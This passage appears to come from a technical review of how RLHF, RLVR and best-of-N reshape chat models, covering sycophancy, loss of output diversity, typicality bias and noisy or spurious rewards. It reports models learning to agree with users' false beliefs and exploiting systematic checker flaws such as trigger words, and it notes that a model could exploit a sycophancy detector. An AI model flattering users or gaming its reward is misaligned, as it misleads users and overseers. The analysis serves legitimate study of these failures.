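where p is the starting model's rate of the behaviour, m₁ is the average factor among responses that show it, and m₀ is the average among those that do not. In the table above, p is 0.3, m₁ is 7.39 and m₀ is 3.01, which gives a rise of 21 percentage points, from 30% to 51%.

The term p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model is evenly split and close to zero when it almost always or almost never shows the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model which is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, will hardly shift. But with the same rewards, a model that agreed with the false belief in only 1% of its replies would agree in 2.4% after training at β = 0.5, and in 42% at β = 0.1.

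The direction of the change can also depend on β. When β is large enough, the direction depends only on the reward tilt, which is the difference between the average rewards of agreeing and correcting responses. A smaller β gives more weight to the highest scores. Suppose the starting model always either corrects or agrees, and every correction scores 0.6. Nine in ten agreeing replies score 0.4, while the tenth is unusually charming and scores 1.4. Agreement scores 0.5 on average, so the tilt is slightly against it, and at β = 1 training makes it rarer. At β = 0.5 the charming replies get enough extra weight that training makes agreement more common, which a developer who checked only average scores would not have predicted.

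Best-of-N changes no parameters. The system samples N replies from the starting model and shows the user the one that the reward model scores highest. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for it:

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the one in question. In the invented example, with N = 2, the user sees an agreeing reply whenever at least one of the two agrees, which happens 51% of the time. That matches the result of training at β = 0.5. By N = 4 the figure is 76%. Only the ranking matters here, so the outcome would be the same if agreement scored a thousandth of a point above correction instead of 0.4.

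Best-of-N and exponential reweighting also behave alike in experiments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applied the exponential formula, in place of best-of-N, to pools of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. Under both methods, gains on a separate "gold" reward, which stands in for true quality, grew in the same way with the number of comparisons. The experiment used the idealised formula rather than a full reinforcement-learning run, so it is better evidence for the link between the two calculations than for any claim about PPO.

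### How comparisons produce a tilt

Neither method creates a preference for agreement. If the reward favours agreement, that preference must come from the comparisons or from how the reward model learned from them. Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, then average over pairs. The reward tilt has the same sign as this average if the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes the raters' choices and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity.

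The learned reward may not tilt towards agreement even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose raters lean 55 to 45 towards agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth pair 99% of them prefer the correction, perhaps because the agreeing reply is absurd. The average log-odds of preferring agreement is then about −0.28, and the learned reward favours correction. When the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the choices, the result holds only if the bias is large compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

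Raters who like to see users affirmed could favour agreement with users on both the left and the right, so balancing the topics in the data would not remove this bias. Shapira and colleagues suggest the bias may arise because a supportive reply feels better to the rater, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. If shared mistakes contribute much to the bias, it should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. They offer this as a conjecture and did not test it.

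They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing response when that quantity is positive. In the table, this is about 0.45. With this penalty, the model agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training, and its rate of correcting rises to 55%. The method needs a detector that can tell agreement from neutrality, and a model in training may learn to exploit that detector's mistakes. It also only restores the starting rate of agreement, so any sycophancy the model had before training remains.

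### When the model's own confidence is the reward

The same formula covers the stricter kind of sharpening that Huang and colleagues analyse. Putting their simplest reward, r = log π_start, into it makes the trained probability proportional to

π_start(y)^(1 + 1/β).

At β = 0.5, this cubes each starting probability and then rescales them to sum to 1. The model in the table would go from correcting the user 50% of the time to 78%, without receiving any information about the Great Wall. If the model had started out agreeing with the user 50% of the time and correcting them 30% of the time, agreement would have risen to 78%.

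Such training can improve answers only where the model's most probable responses are also its best. Huang and colleagues argue that this is often true in reasoning, and that the improvement is not trivial to obtain by other means, because calculating the probability of a given response is easy but finding the most probable response can require an impractical amount of computation. To test the idea, they sampled 50 responses per question, kept the most probable one, and compared the results with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next token at each step. Across seven models and six sets of reasoning and science questions, accuracy rose in 24 of the 42 combinations and fell in 18, with relative changes from −15% to +127%.

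Even in reasoning, a model's confidence is an unreliable guide to quality. In conversation, the most probable reply may just be the most conventional one. RLHF may already partly reward a model's confidence, unnoticed, through typicality bias, which is raters' tendency to prefer familiar text.

### Is a good reply easier to recognise than to write?

Training improves quality only if better responses tend to get higher rewards. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the generation-verification gap, which is the rise in average quality when a verifier's scores are used to reweight a model's responses. If g is true quality, the covariance formula gives the size of the gap for exponential reweighting. The gap is positive when the weights correlate positively with quality among the responses the model produces.

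Song and colleagues had base models judge their own answers, then filtered the answers by those judgements. On grade-school and competition mathematics, filtering raised the accuracy of most medium-sized and large models, but usually not of the smallest. On trivia questions it changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, although the largest Qwen2 model answered 41% of them correctly. Judging a trivia answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. Small sudoku puzzles are easy to check in principle, but only the largest models could check them well enough to benefit. Filtering raised the largest Qwen2 model's sudoku accuracy from about 9% to 26%.

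*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* uses the idea to explain why RLHF can work better than training the chatbot directly on human comparisons, even though the reward model can contain no information about preferences that the comparisons lack. It proves that the two methods produce the same model under ideal conditions, including that the reward model and the chatbot can represent the same set of preferences. But in practice, on a summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o preferred the directly trained model's summaries to human-written ones 50% of the time. Training on fresh samples ranked by a reward model raised this to 56%, with the same loss function and the same human data.

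The proposed explanation is that a rule for judging summaries is simpler than a procedure for writing them, so a reward model can learn the rule from fewer comparisons. Two further tests removed that difference in complexity. When summaries could contain only two words, the extra stage raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the score was word overlap with a reference summary that the model couldn't see, the extra stage didn't help. These results fit the explanation, but they come from small models on one task, and in the main test GPT-4o judged the summaries instead of people.

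None of these experiments covered advice or emotional support, so whether conversation has such a gap is partly a matter of argument. It almost certainly does in some respects, because many people who couldn't write a good letter of condolence can recognise one, and most readers quickly notice whether a reply is clear, polite and relevant. A model that writes several replies and learns from such judgements should improve in those respects.

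Correcting a false belief is more like the trivia questions. A rater who also believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will not mark down a reply that agrees with it. Advice is even harder to judge, because raters see it before anyone has acted on it. A rater comparing two replies to someone who wants to leave their job may easily see which is kinder but not know which will lead to a better outcome.

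In conversation, the gap may therefore be wide for being liked but narrow or absent for doing good. If *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* is right that RLHF owes its efficiency to simple rules of judgement, this could be a problem here, because "agrees with the user" is a simpler rule than "will help this person over the next year", and a reward model could learn it from far fewer comparisons. The summarisation experiments don't show that this happens, but they make it a reasonable worry.

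### How real training departs from the formula

The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum separately for every prompt, with a working KL penalty. Real runs don't strictly meet any of these assumptions, and the failures affect different conclusions.

Stopping training early weakens the argument least. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) considers training in rounds, where each round starts from the previous round's model and penalizes divergence from it. If every round finds its exact optimum, K rounds at β give the same model as one round at β/K. A run that stops after a few rounds therefore resembles a run with a larger β, and the formula still describes it. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that PPO with a KL penalty approximates steps of this kind, which is some reason to think the argument also applies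 when rounds don't reach their exact optimum.

The result about rounds also implies that developers who keep moving the reference point to their latest model can end up far from the original model, even if no single round changes it very much. Five exact rounds at β = 0.5 amount to one at β = 0.1, and in the invented example they would raise agreement from 30% to 97%.

For RLVR, setting β to zero, as Yin and colleagues did, seems to matter less than expected. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty. Its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed, whereas models that learned the new tasks equally well through SFT lost much of their earlier ability. Reinforcement learning on only the correct samples did about as well, so the benefit seems to come from training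 on the model's own responses. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training without a penalty produces the model closest to the starting model among all those that always earn the full reward.

That proof covers only rewards of 1 and 0, and it assumes that any blend of two available models is also available, which is not generally true of neural networks. Even if it applied to RLHF, it would give little reason to expect the model to stay near its starting point. With a verifier, many models earn a perfect score, so it matters that training picks the one nearest its starting point. With a reward model that ranks a single reply highest for each prompt, only one model earns the maximum, and it gives that reply every time. Without a penalty, only the limits of the training process, such as stopping early, keep a chatbot from becoming that model.

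Some runs that do include a penalty still don't optimise the stated objective. Calculating the exact KL divergence takes too much computation, so programs estimate it from samples. Shah and colleagues show that GRPO's usual way of including the estimate pushes the model in a somewhat different direction from the true penalty. The older practice in RLHF with PPO, which subtracts a simple estimate from the reward, gives the right direction on average when the model trains on fresh samples of its own. In this respect, traditional RLHF is closer to the formula than much of the RLVR research.

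The most serious problem is that the formula sets the probabilities for each prompt independently, while a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts and cannot represent every combination of probabilities. Dymetman argues that, because of this limit, a small β favours models that concentrate probability on a few outputs, even in RLVR. In an example with five possible outputs, three of them correct, one candidate model is right 93% of the time and keeps nearly the ideal variety. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Once β is small enough, the second model scores better on the objective, though the first is much closer to the ideal. This may be part of why RLVR narrows a model's answers even though the formula implies that it should keep them all.

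Because a chatbot uses the same network for every prompt, training could carry a habit from one kind of prompt to another. Suppose raters prefer agreement when users talk about their taste in music and correction when users get a fact wrong. The reweighting formula predicts more agreement on the music prompts and less on the factual ones. If the network doesn't separate the two kinds cleanly, it might become more agreeable on both. The covariance theorem, applied to the factual prompts alone, would then wrongly predict less agreement on them.

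### Which conclusions hold up

RLHF should make a behaviour more common when the starting model's higher-scoring replies tend to show it, at least when training is weak and results are averaged over many similar prompts. This claim about direction is more reliable than the exact percentages, which are not forecasts for any real chatbot. For best-of-N, the direction claim requires no assumptions about training, because the theorem describes exactly what the sampling procedure does.

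Reweighting therefore describes what the reward and the penalty jointly favour in RLHF as well as in RLVR. The tendency to favour correct answers does not carry over, because it came from the rewards of 1, 0 and 0 in the RLVR calculation, and changing only those numbers reversed the result. The guarantee that equally good responses keep their relative frequencies does not carry over either, because a reward model seldom gives two replies the same score.

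The effect on a particular chatbot also depends on how often the starting model already gives the rewarded reply, which is an input to the formula. In the table, the starting model corrected the user half the time. If it had done so once in ten thousand replies, the verifier rewards at β = 0.5 would have raised that to about seven in ten thousand, and a user would not have noticed the difference.

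## Are a chat model's answers already available in its base model?

Research from 2023 and 2024 suggested that, for ordinary questions, base models already contain most of what chat models write, and that chat training selects this material and combines it into fuller answers. The evidence is fairly good for knowledge and general content, but much weaker on how often a base model would write the same reply without help. Most of the evidence measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training.

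### Prompting a model that nobody has fine-tuned

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it an assistant's format and style. It came from LIMA, a 2023 project that produced a good chatbot with SFT on only 1,000 examples. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested the idea more directly in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, an open model trained with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 requests. For each token in its answers, they gave the base version of Llama 2 the request and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly the base model ranked the chat model's next token.

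The base model ranked the chat model's chosen token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the exceptions were words such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". In an example about dogs, the base model could supply the answer "Chihuahua" once the reply had begun "Thank you for asking! The". Two other chat models, trained with SFT but without RLHF, gave similar results, so the pattern isn't specific to training with a reward.

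These percentages don't measure how often the base model would write the whole answer, because in the test it predicts each token from the chat model's preceding words. In a 250-token answer, about 20 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three. If the base model gave each of those a 5% chance, it would produce all 20 about once in 10^26 attempts, even if it got every other token right. That figure exaggerates the difficulty of producing an equally useful answer, since many paraphrases would serve the user just as well. Still, a model can match another on most tokens and almost never write the same reply.

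Some words that Lin and colleagues class as stylistic also matter more in conversation than the label suggests. If a user says that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, "However" in the reply probably introduces a correction. A small share of the tokens could therefore account for most of the difference between a candid model and a flattering one.

Lin and colleagues also tried to get good answers from base models with a prompt alone. Their prompt, URIAL, contains general instructions and three example exchanges, about 1,000 tokens. OpenAI's models scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, safety and three other qualities. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 3.33 with a plain question-and-answer template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of the version trained with RLHF. The 7-billion-parameter base model rose from 2.90 to 4.33, still below the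 4.47 of its chat version.

But the URIAL prompt itself contained some of the results of chat training. Lin and colleagues modelled its style on ChatGPT's answers, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. One of its three examples shows a considerate reply to someone who asks how to torture a friend who stole their money. On safety, the smaller base model scored 1.57 with the plain template and 4.29 with URIAL. The model could evidently imitate a considerate assistant after seeing an example, but it seldom behaved like one otherwise. Lin and colleagues thought fine-tuning might still be necessary for mathematics, code and interactive agents.

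### Several answers gathered into one

A base model gives more varied answers than a chat model. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether anything useful is lost when the variety shrinks. If someone asks how to manage their time better, a base model might suggest a to-do list in one sample, fewer meetings in another, and produce a scrap of computer code in a third. A chat model tends to write one long reply that includes both suggestions and leaves out the code. Its replies closely resemble one another, but each contains more than any single reply from the base model.

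Lake and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat on 50 open-ended questions, many of them requests for suggestions or advice, and on 434 contested yes-or-no questions. They measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of distinct word stems the answers shared by the number that appeared in either. Two answers with 100 stems each and 50 in common would score 50/150, or 0.33. On the open-ended questions, the average similarity between answers to the same question was 0.11 for the base model and 0.34 for the chat model. Length may explain part of that rise, since the chat answers averaged 552 words and the base answers 149, and longer answers to the same question have more chances to share words.

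They then checked whether the chat model had dropped useful information. For each open-ended question, they compared one chat answer with five base answers. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how fully the chat answer covered its information. The chat answer usually covered the information in helpful base answers, and what it missed came mainly from unhelpful ones. GPT-4 is a chat model, so it may rate an answer as helpful partly because it reads like a chat answer.

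The chat model's tendency to gather material into one answer was clearer on contested questions. Most of the base model's answers argued for yes or for no, while most of the chat model's presented both sides. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, where one answer covers the range of reasonable views. Reweighting could produce this change, because the base model sometimes presented both sides and training could have made those answers common. But the experiment didn't track individual responses, so it can't rule out that the chat model learned to combine material that appeared in separate base-model answers.

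In a second experiment, Lake and colleagues tried to make the base model reproduce the chat model's answers. Their most successful prompt contained similar questions with the chat model's answers, followed by the new question and a summary of the chat model's answer to it. They drew five samples and kept the one closest to the chat answer. On the open-ended questions, the similarity between this sample and the chat answer averaged 0.33, compared with 0.34 between two chat answers to the same question. On the contested questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. Lake and colleagues conclude that current training methods "capture but do not extend" the useful part of the base model's behaviour.

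The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The base model was given a summary of what to say, so the test mainly shows that it could turn an outline into a chat-like answer. The comparison also used the best of five base samples but the average similarity of chat answers, which favours the base model. And two replies can share a third of their combined vocabulary without being equally good for the person who asked, since "you should leave him" and "you should not leave him" differ by only one word.

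This also isn't a coverage test like pass@k. To test whether the base model can produce a certain kind of reply, researchers would have to draw many samples from it without hints and decide which ones count as that kind of reply.

### A test on newer models

Both studies used models from 2023. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined the loss of variety in Olmo 3, an open family whose developers release the model after each stage of training. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers to each prompt. To measure variety of meaning, they turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content and calculated the average distance between answers to the same prompt. The average was 0.32 for the base model and 0.11 to 0.12 for the two finished models.

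Karouzos and colleagues tested one half of Lake and colleagues' explanation, that variety falls because bad answers disappear. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured variety among all the answers and then among only the correct ones. If training only removed errors, the correct answers would remain as varied as before. This was nearly true on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where less than 10% of the loss in variety remained among correct answers. The share was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format. They conclude that training both removes bad answers and reduces variety among correct ones, in proportions that depend on the task.

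Nobody can divide the loss in this way for advice or consolation. The closest task in the Olmo experiment is story writing. For each prompt, the base model's 16 stories were equivalent to 6.9 distinct ones, and the finished models' to about 2.6. The finished models' stories were much more alike, but an AI judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested values, one of the two training sequences removed 78% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues note that their measures cannot show whether any views disappeared, or which ones. A model might keep all the important views but phrase them more uniformly, or it might drop one and still vary its wording.

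### Why familiar answers win

Part of the narrowing may come from the raters. Psychologists have long found that people prefer what is familiar and easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argue that this typicality bias enters the reward and makes a model repeat itself. They write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_start(y),

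where r_true is the reply's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (They also allow for a noise term that is the same for every reply to a prompt, which cancels out.) Under the reweighting formula, each reply's probability after ideal training is then proportional to

π_start(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β).

Suppose three replies are equally useful, and the starting model gives them with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If α/β = 1, training squares these probabilities, giving 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their total, 0.38, gives the new probabilities: 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The most common reply becomes more common even though it is no better than the others.

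This is sharpening in the strict sense that Huang and colleagues use, with α in place of the 1 in their simplest reward. It differs from sycophancy because it favours whatever the starting model says most often, whether or not that pleases the user. Suppose we add typicality bias to the approval rewards in the Great Wall example, with α and β both 0.5. The starting model corrects the user 50% of the time. Training lowers that to 38% without the bias but raises it to 52% with the bias, and agreement rises to 42% instead of 51%. If the starting model had agreed 50% of the time and corrected the user 30% of the time, the bias and the approval rewards would both have favoured agreement, which would have reached 83%.

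Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether raters have this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with those from another base model, GLM 4.5. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had odds about 1.4 to 1.5 times as high of being rated more helpful.

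In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was also the more probable one in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model used to compute the probabilities. Some of those preferences came from GPT-4 instead of people.

The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but this preference may not be a mistake. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more probable. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. If every reply were 200 tokens long, an estimated α of 0.57 would correspond to only about 0.003 in the formula, and α/β would reach 1 only if β were also that small. The measured bias could therefore have a considerable effect on raters' choices between two replies and still sharpen the distribution over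 whole replies much less than in the worked example.

Another gap arises when RLHF starts from an SFT model, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured typicality with base models. If raters prefer replies that are probable under the base model, training multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by a power of the base model's. This is strict sharpening only if the two models rank replies in the same order.

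Verbalized Sampling makes a chat model's answers more varied by changing only the prompt. A chat model asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee may tell the same one every time. With Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for five jokes and their probabilities. In tests on poems with several commercial and open models, the average diversity score was 11.4 for ordinary requests and 21.9 with this method. Requests for a list without probabilities scored 18.3, so much of the gain came from asking for several poems at once. With both kinds of list, the chat models could still write many poems that they almost never offered in response to an ordinary request.

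### Which stage removes the variety?

Some variety disappears before preference training begins, so raters' preferences cannot explain that loss. Two of the projects above measured variety after SFT and again after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the chatbot directly on comparisons and, in theory, has the same ideal solution as RLHF.

| Models | What researchers measured | Share of base model's variety after SFT | After DPO |
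|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | Meaning, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Meaning, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% |
| Tulu 3 70B | Meaning, poems | 46% | 24% |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in all three cases, but its effect depended on the training examples. Olmo 3 Think learned from long worked answers written by only two other models. Olmo 3 Instruct started from the Think model after SFT, then learned from a broader mixture of sources and regained much of the lost variety. DPO removed more variety from Instruct than from Think, perhaps because Think had little left. With Verbalized Sampling, the Tulu model after DPO reached about 67% of the base model's variety, compared with 24% for ordinary requests.

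A final stage of RLVR changed the Olmo models only slightly, taking Think back up to 38% and Instruct down to 34%. When the developers applied RLVR to the base model without SFT or DPO, the resulting models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. However, they solved only 50% to 61% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think, so some of that variety was in their wrong answers.

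A different kind of test points to losses at every stage of post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) asked models to choose at random according to stated probabilities. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 trials, although it could describe the distribution correctly when asked. The paper measures error as the share of probability that would have to move for a model's answers to match the request. In OLMo 2, an earlier version of Olmo, this error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR.

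The same error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 between the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, whose developers say they trained the chat version with SFT and without RLHF. A version of Qwen2.5 with continued pretraining on a huge amount of code did about as well as the original base model, while the chat version did much worse, so additional training alone was not the cause.

None of these experiments isolates RLHF as earlier sections described it, with a reward model scoring fresh replies. Kirk and colleagues studied that kind of training in 2024. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that Kirk's team found RLHF with PPO reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. So preference training can reduce variety, but we can't attribute all the sameness of chatbots to human approval.

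### When variety does not collapse

A base model may be a poor standard for how varied answers should be, since some of its variety is nonsense. Skobelev and colleagues instead compared models with people. They measured how likely two answers to the same prompt were to match or, for computer programs, how similar they were on average. They expressed the comparison as a ratio, with values above 1 meaning that the model's answers were more alike than people's. On three large social surveys, three of four small chat models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than human programmers did.

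SFT on enough human answers brought all four models close to 1 on the surveys. On the programs, it moved them towards 1 whether they started above or below it. This fits the Olmo results, because a model can learn how much people differ by imitating thousands of survey respondents, but it learns a narrow range if it imitates only two teachers.

The KL penalty might seem to guarantee variety, because it ties the model to a varied starting point. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) takes this view. The paper proves that if the starting model gives every response some probability, the ideal solution does too, and it describes this as preventing collapse. But "some probability" can be very little. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on RLVR, gives a lower bound for the favourite. If a response starts with probability p and outscores every other by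 at least Δ, its probability after ideal training is at least

p / (p + (1 − p) exp(−Δ/β)).

If β were 0.05, a reply that began at 1% probability and scored 0.4 higher than the next-best reply would end up with at least 97%. All the other replies would still be possible.

Training without a penalty also tends to concentrate probability on fewer outcomes. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyse a simple learner that chooses among a few outcomes and gradually adjusts its preferences to earn more reward. The push towards each outcome equals its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average.

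Suppose 50% of replies correct the user gently, 30% correct the user bluntly, and 20% agree with the user. Both kinds of correction get a reward of 1, and agreement gets 0. The average reward is 0.8, so each kind of correction has an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying that advantage by each kind's share of replies gives a push of 0.10 for gentle corrections and 0.06 for blunt ones, so the more common kind increases its lead even though both get the same reward.

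Sinha and colleagues argue that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to prevent collapse. In the exact solution with a penalty, equally rewarded replies keep their relative frequencies, so the argument matters most for runs that use no penalty or stop short of that solution. Their experiments used grid puzzles, reasoning problems with several valid answers, and molecule design, so the size of the effect in chat training is unknown. The Olmo models' RLVR stage used no penalty and changed the average by only four or five percentage points, so removing the penalty does not always destroy variety.

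### Less variety can accompany wider reach

In Yang's controlled mathematics runs, SFT narrowed the range of answers but still raised success at every number of attempts, so a loss of variety doesn't prove that chat training adds nothing.

The same could happen in conversation. A base model might console people in ten ways and the chat model in only three, one of which the base model almost never produced. A diversity score would show a large loss but not the addition. To find the addition, researchers would have to search the base model's unaided answers for that kind of reply, and 5 or 16 samples per prompt would be far too few to establish that it was missing.

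## What is amplified when the approval signal is wrong?

Human raters and the programs that check mathematics both make mistakes. The effect on the trained model depends less on how often these mistakes happen than on whether they follow a pattern. Random errors mostly slow learning down, while errors that consistently favour one kind of response push the model further toward that kind of response as training continues.

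### Random and systematic errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed RLVR with an unreliable checker. They describe the checker by a single number:

J = (share of correct responses it accepts) − (share of wrong responses it accepts).

A perfect checker has J = 1, and a coin toss has J = 0. A checker that accepts 80% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.5. In their simplified model of GRPO, the probability p of a wrong response changes at the rate

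−η × J × p²(1 − p)² / σ,

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether wrong responses become rarer or more common. Above zero, noise delays learning but doesn't reverse it. Below zero, wrong responses eventually take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy rose or fell on either side of J = 0, as predicted.

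The reweighting formula gives nearly the same answer. If the errors are redrawn each time a response is scored, only the response's average reward matters, and the averages for correct and wrong responses differ by J instead of 1. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(J/β). A checker with J = 0.5 has the same effect as a perfect checker with β twice as large. So with a KL penalty, random error should also lower the final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report this pattern in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies.

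Random mistakes by human raters have a similar effect. If 73% of raters prefer the warm reply to the blunt one, but one choice in five is entered the wrong way round, the recorded share falls to 64% and the difference in reward falls from about 1 to about 0.57. The reward model still scores the warm reply higher.

Models differ in how much of this noise they tolerate. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

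An error is systematic when it depends on some property of the response, such as a keyword or a tone. Unlike random errors, systematic ones can be exploited, because a model can learn to produce that property. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, built arithmetic tasks in which the checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". First-attempt accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger was opening with the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause this kind of damage. The harm depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward it brought.

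Agreement with the user could easily meet both conditions. A chat model often agrees with people before RLHF begins, so training doesn't depend on a rare behavior turning up by chance. If raters reliably prefer agreement on some subject, agreeing also earns extra reward.

An average over all prompts can hide this kind of error. A reward model might have J = 0.5 on nine-tenths of prompts and J = −0.3 on the rest, where users state false beliefs. Its average J would be positive, at 0.42, but training would still push the language model towards wrong replies on that tenth. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports something similar for code. Some wrong programs passed the unit tests, but the tests separated right from wrong on average, and training did not make wrong programs more common overall in any of three model families. Yet close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak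 tests went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on a predictable set of tasks.

### Mathematics training with meaningless rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model can learn from a reward that carries no information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH500 on the first attempt.

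| Reward | Responses that earned 1 | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that matched the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that matched the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Those that matched a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put any answer in a box | 13.8 |

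The results were very different in other model families. OLMo2-7B made a large gain only with the correct-answer reward, and the spurious rewards left Llama models about where they were or made them worse. So Qwen's gain came from something in its pretraining that reinforcement learning could bring out whether or not the reward favored it.

Shao and colleagues identified one such habit, which they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote a Python program as part of its solution and then predicted the program's output, though it could not run code. It did this in 65% of its MATH500 responses. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28%. Under every weak or spurious reward, the share of responses with code rose to around 90% or more, and accuracy rose with it. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the total accuracy gain came from questions on which the model switched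 from ordinary language to code.

Shao and colleagues also tested the coding habit directly by making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python". Its accuracy rose by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by nearly 22 points, because that model had no useful coding habit to draw on. When they gave the format reward only to responses without Python, it stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But the incorrect-answer reward still helped on MATH500 under the same restriction, so code reasoning isn't the whole explanation. They suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that a response had to reach a clear final answer to match any label.

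Improvement from random rewards is harder to explain, because these rewards should push the probability of each response up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's previous probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Common tokens therefore gain at the expense of rare ones, even when the reward is random. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping in three different ways, the steady improvement disappeared, and separate runs got better or worse by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how spread out the model's choices are, and doesn't extract information from the reward.

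Another explanation is that Qwen's training data already included the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) retested random and inverted rewards and attributes unreliable results to contamination of the benchmark data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training on such rewards triggers recall of memorised answers. Its method assumes part of that conclusion, since it counts any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. Still, results on newer questions give the memorisation account some support. On AIME 2025, written after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards, while the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

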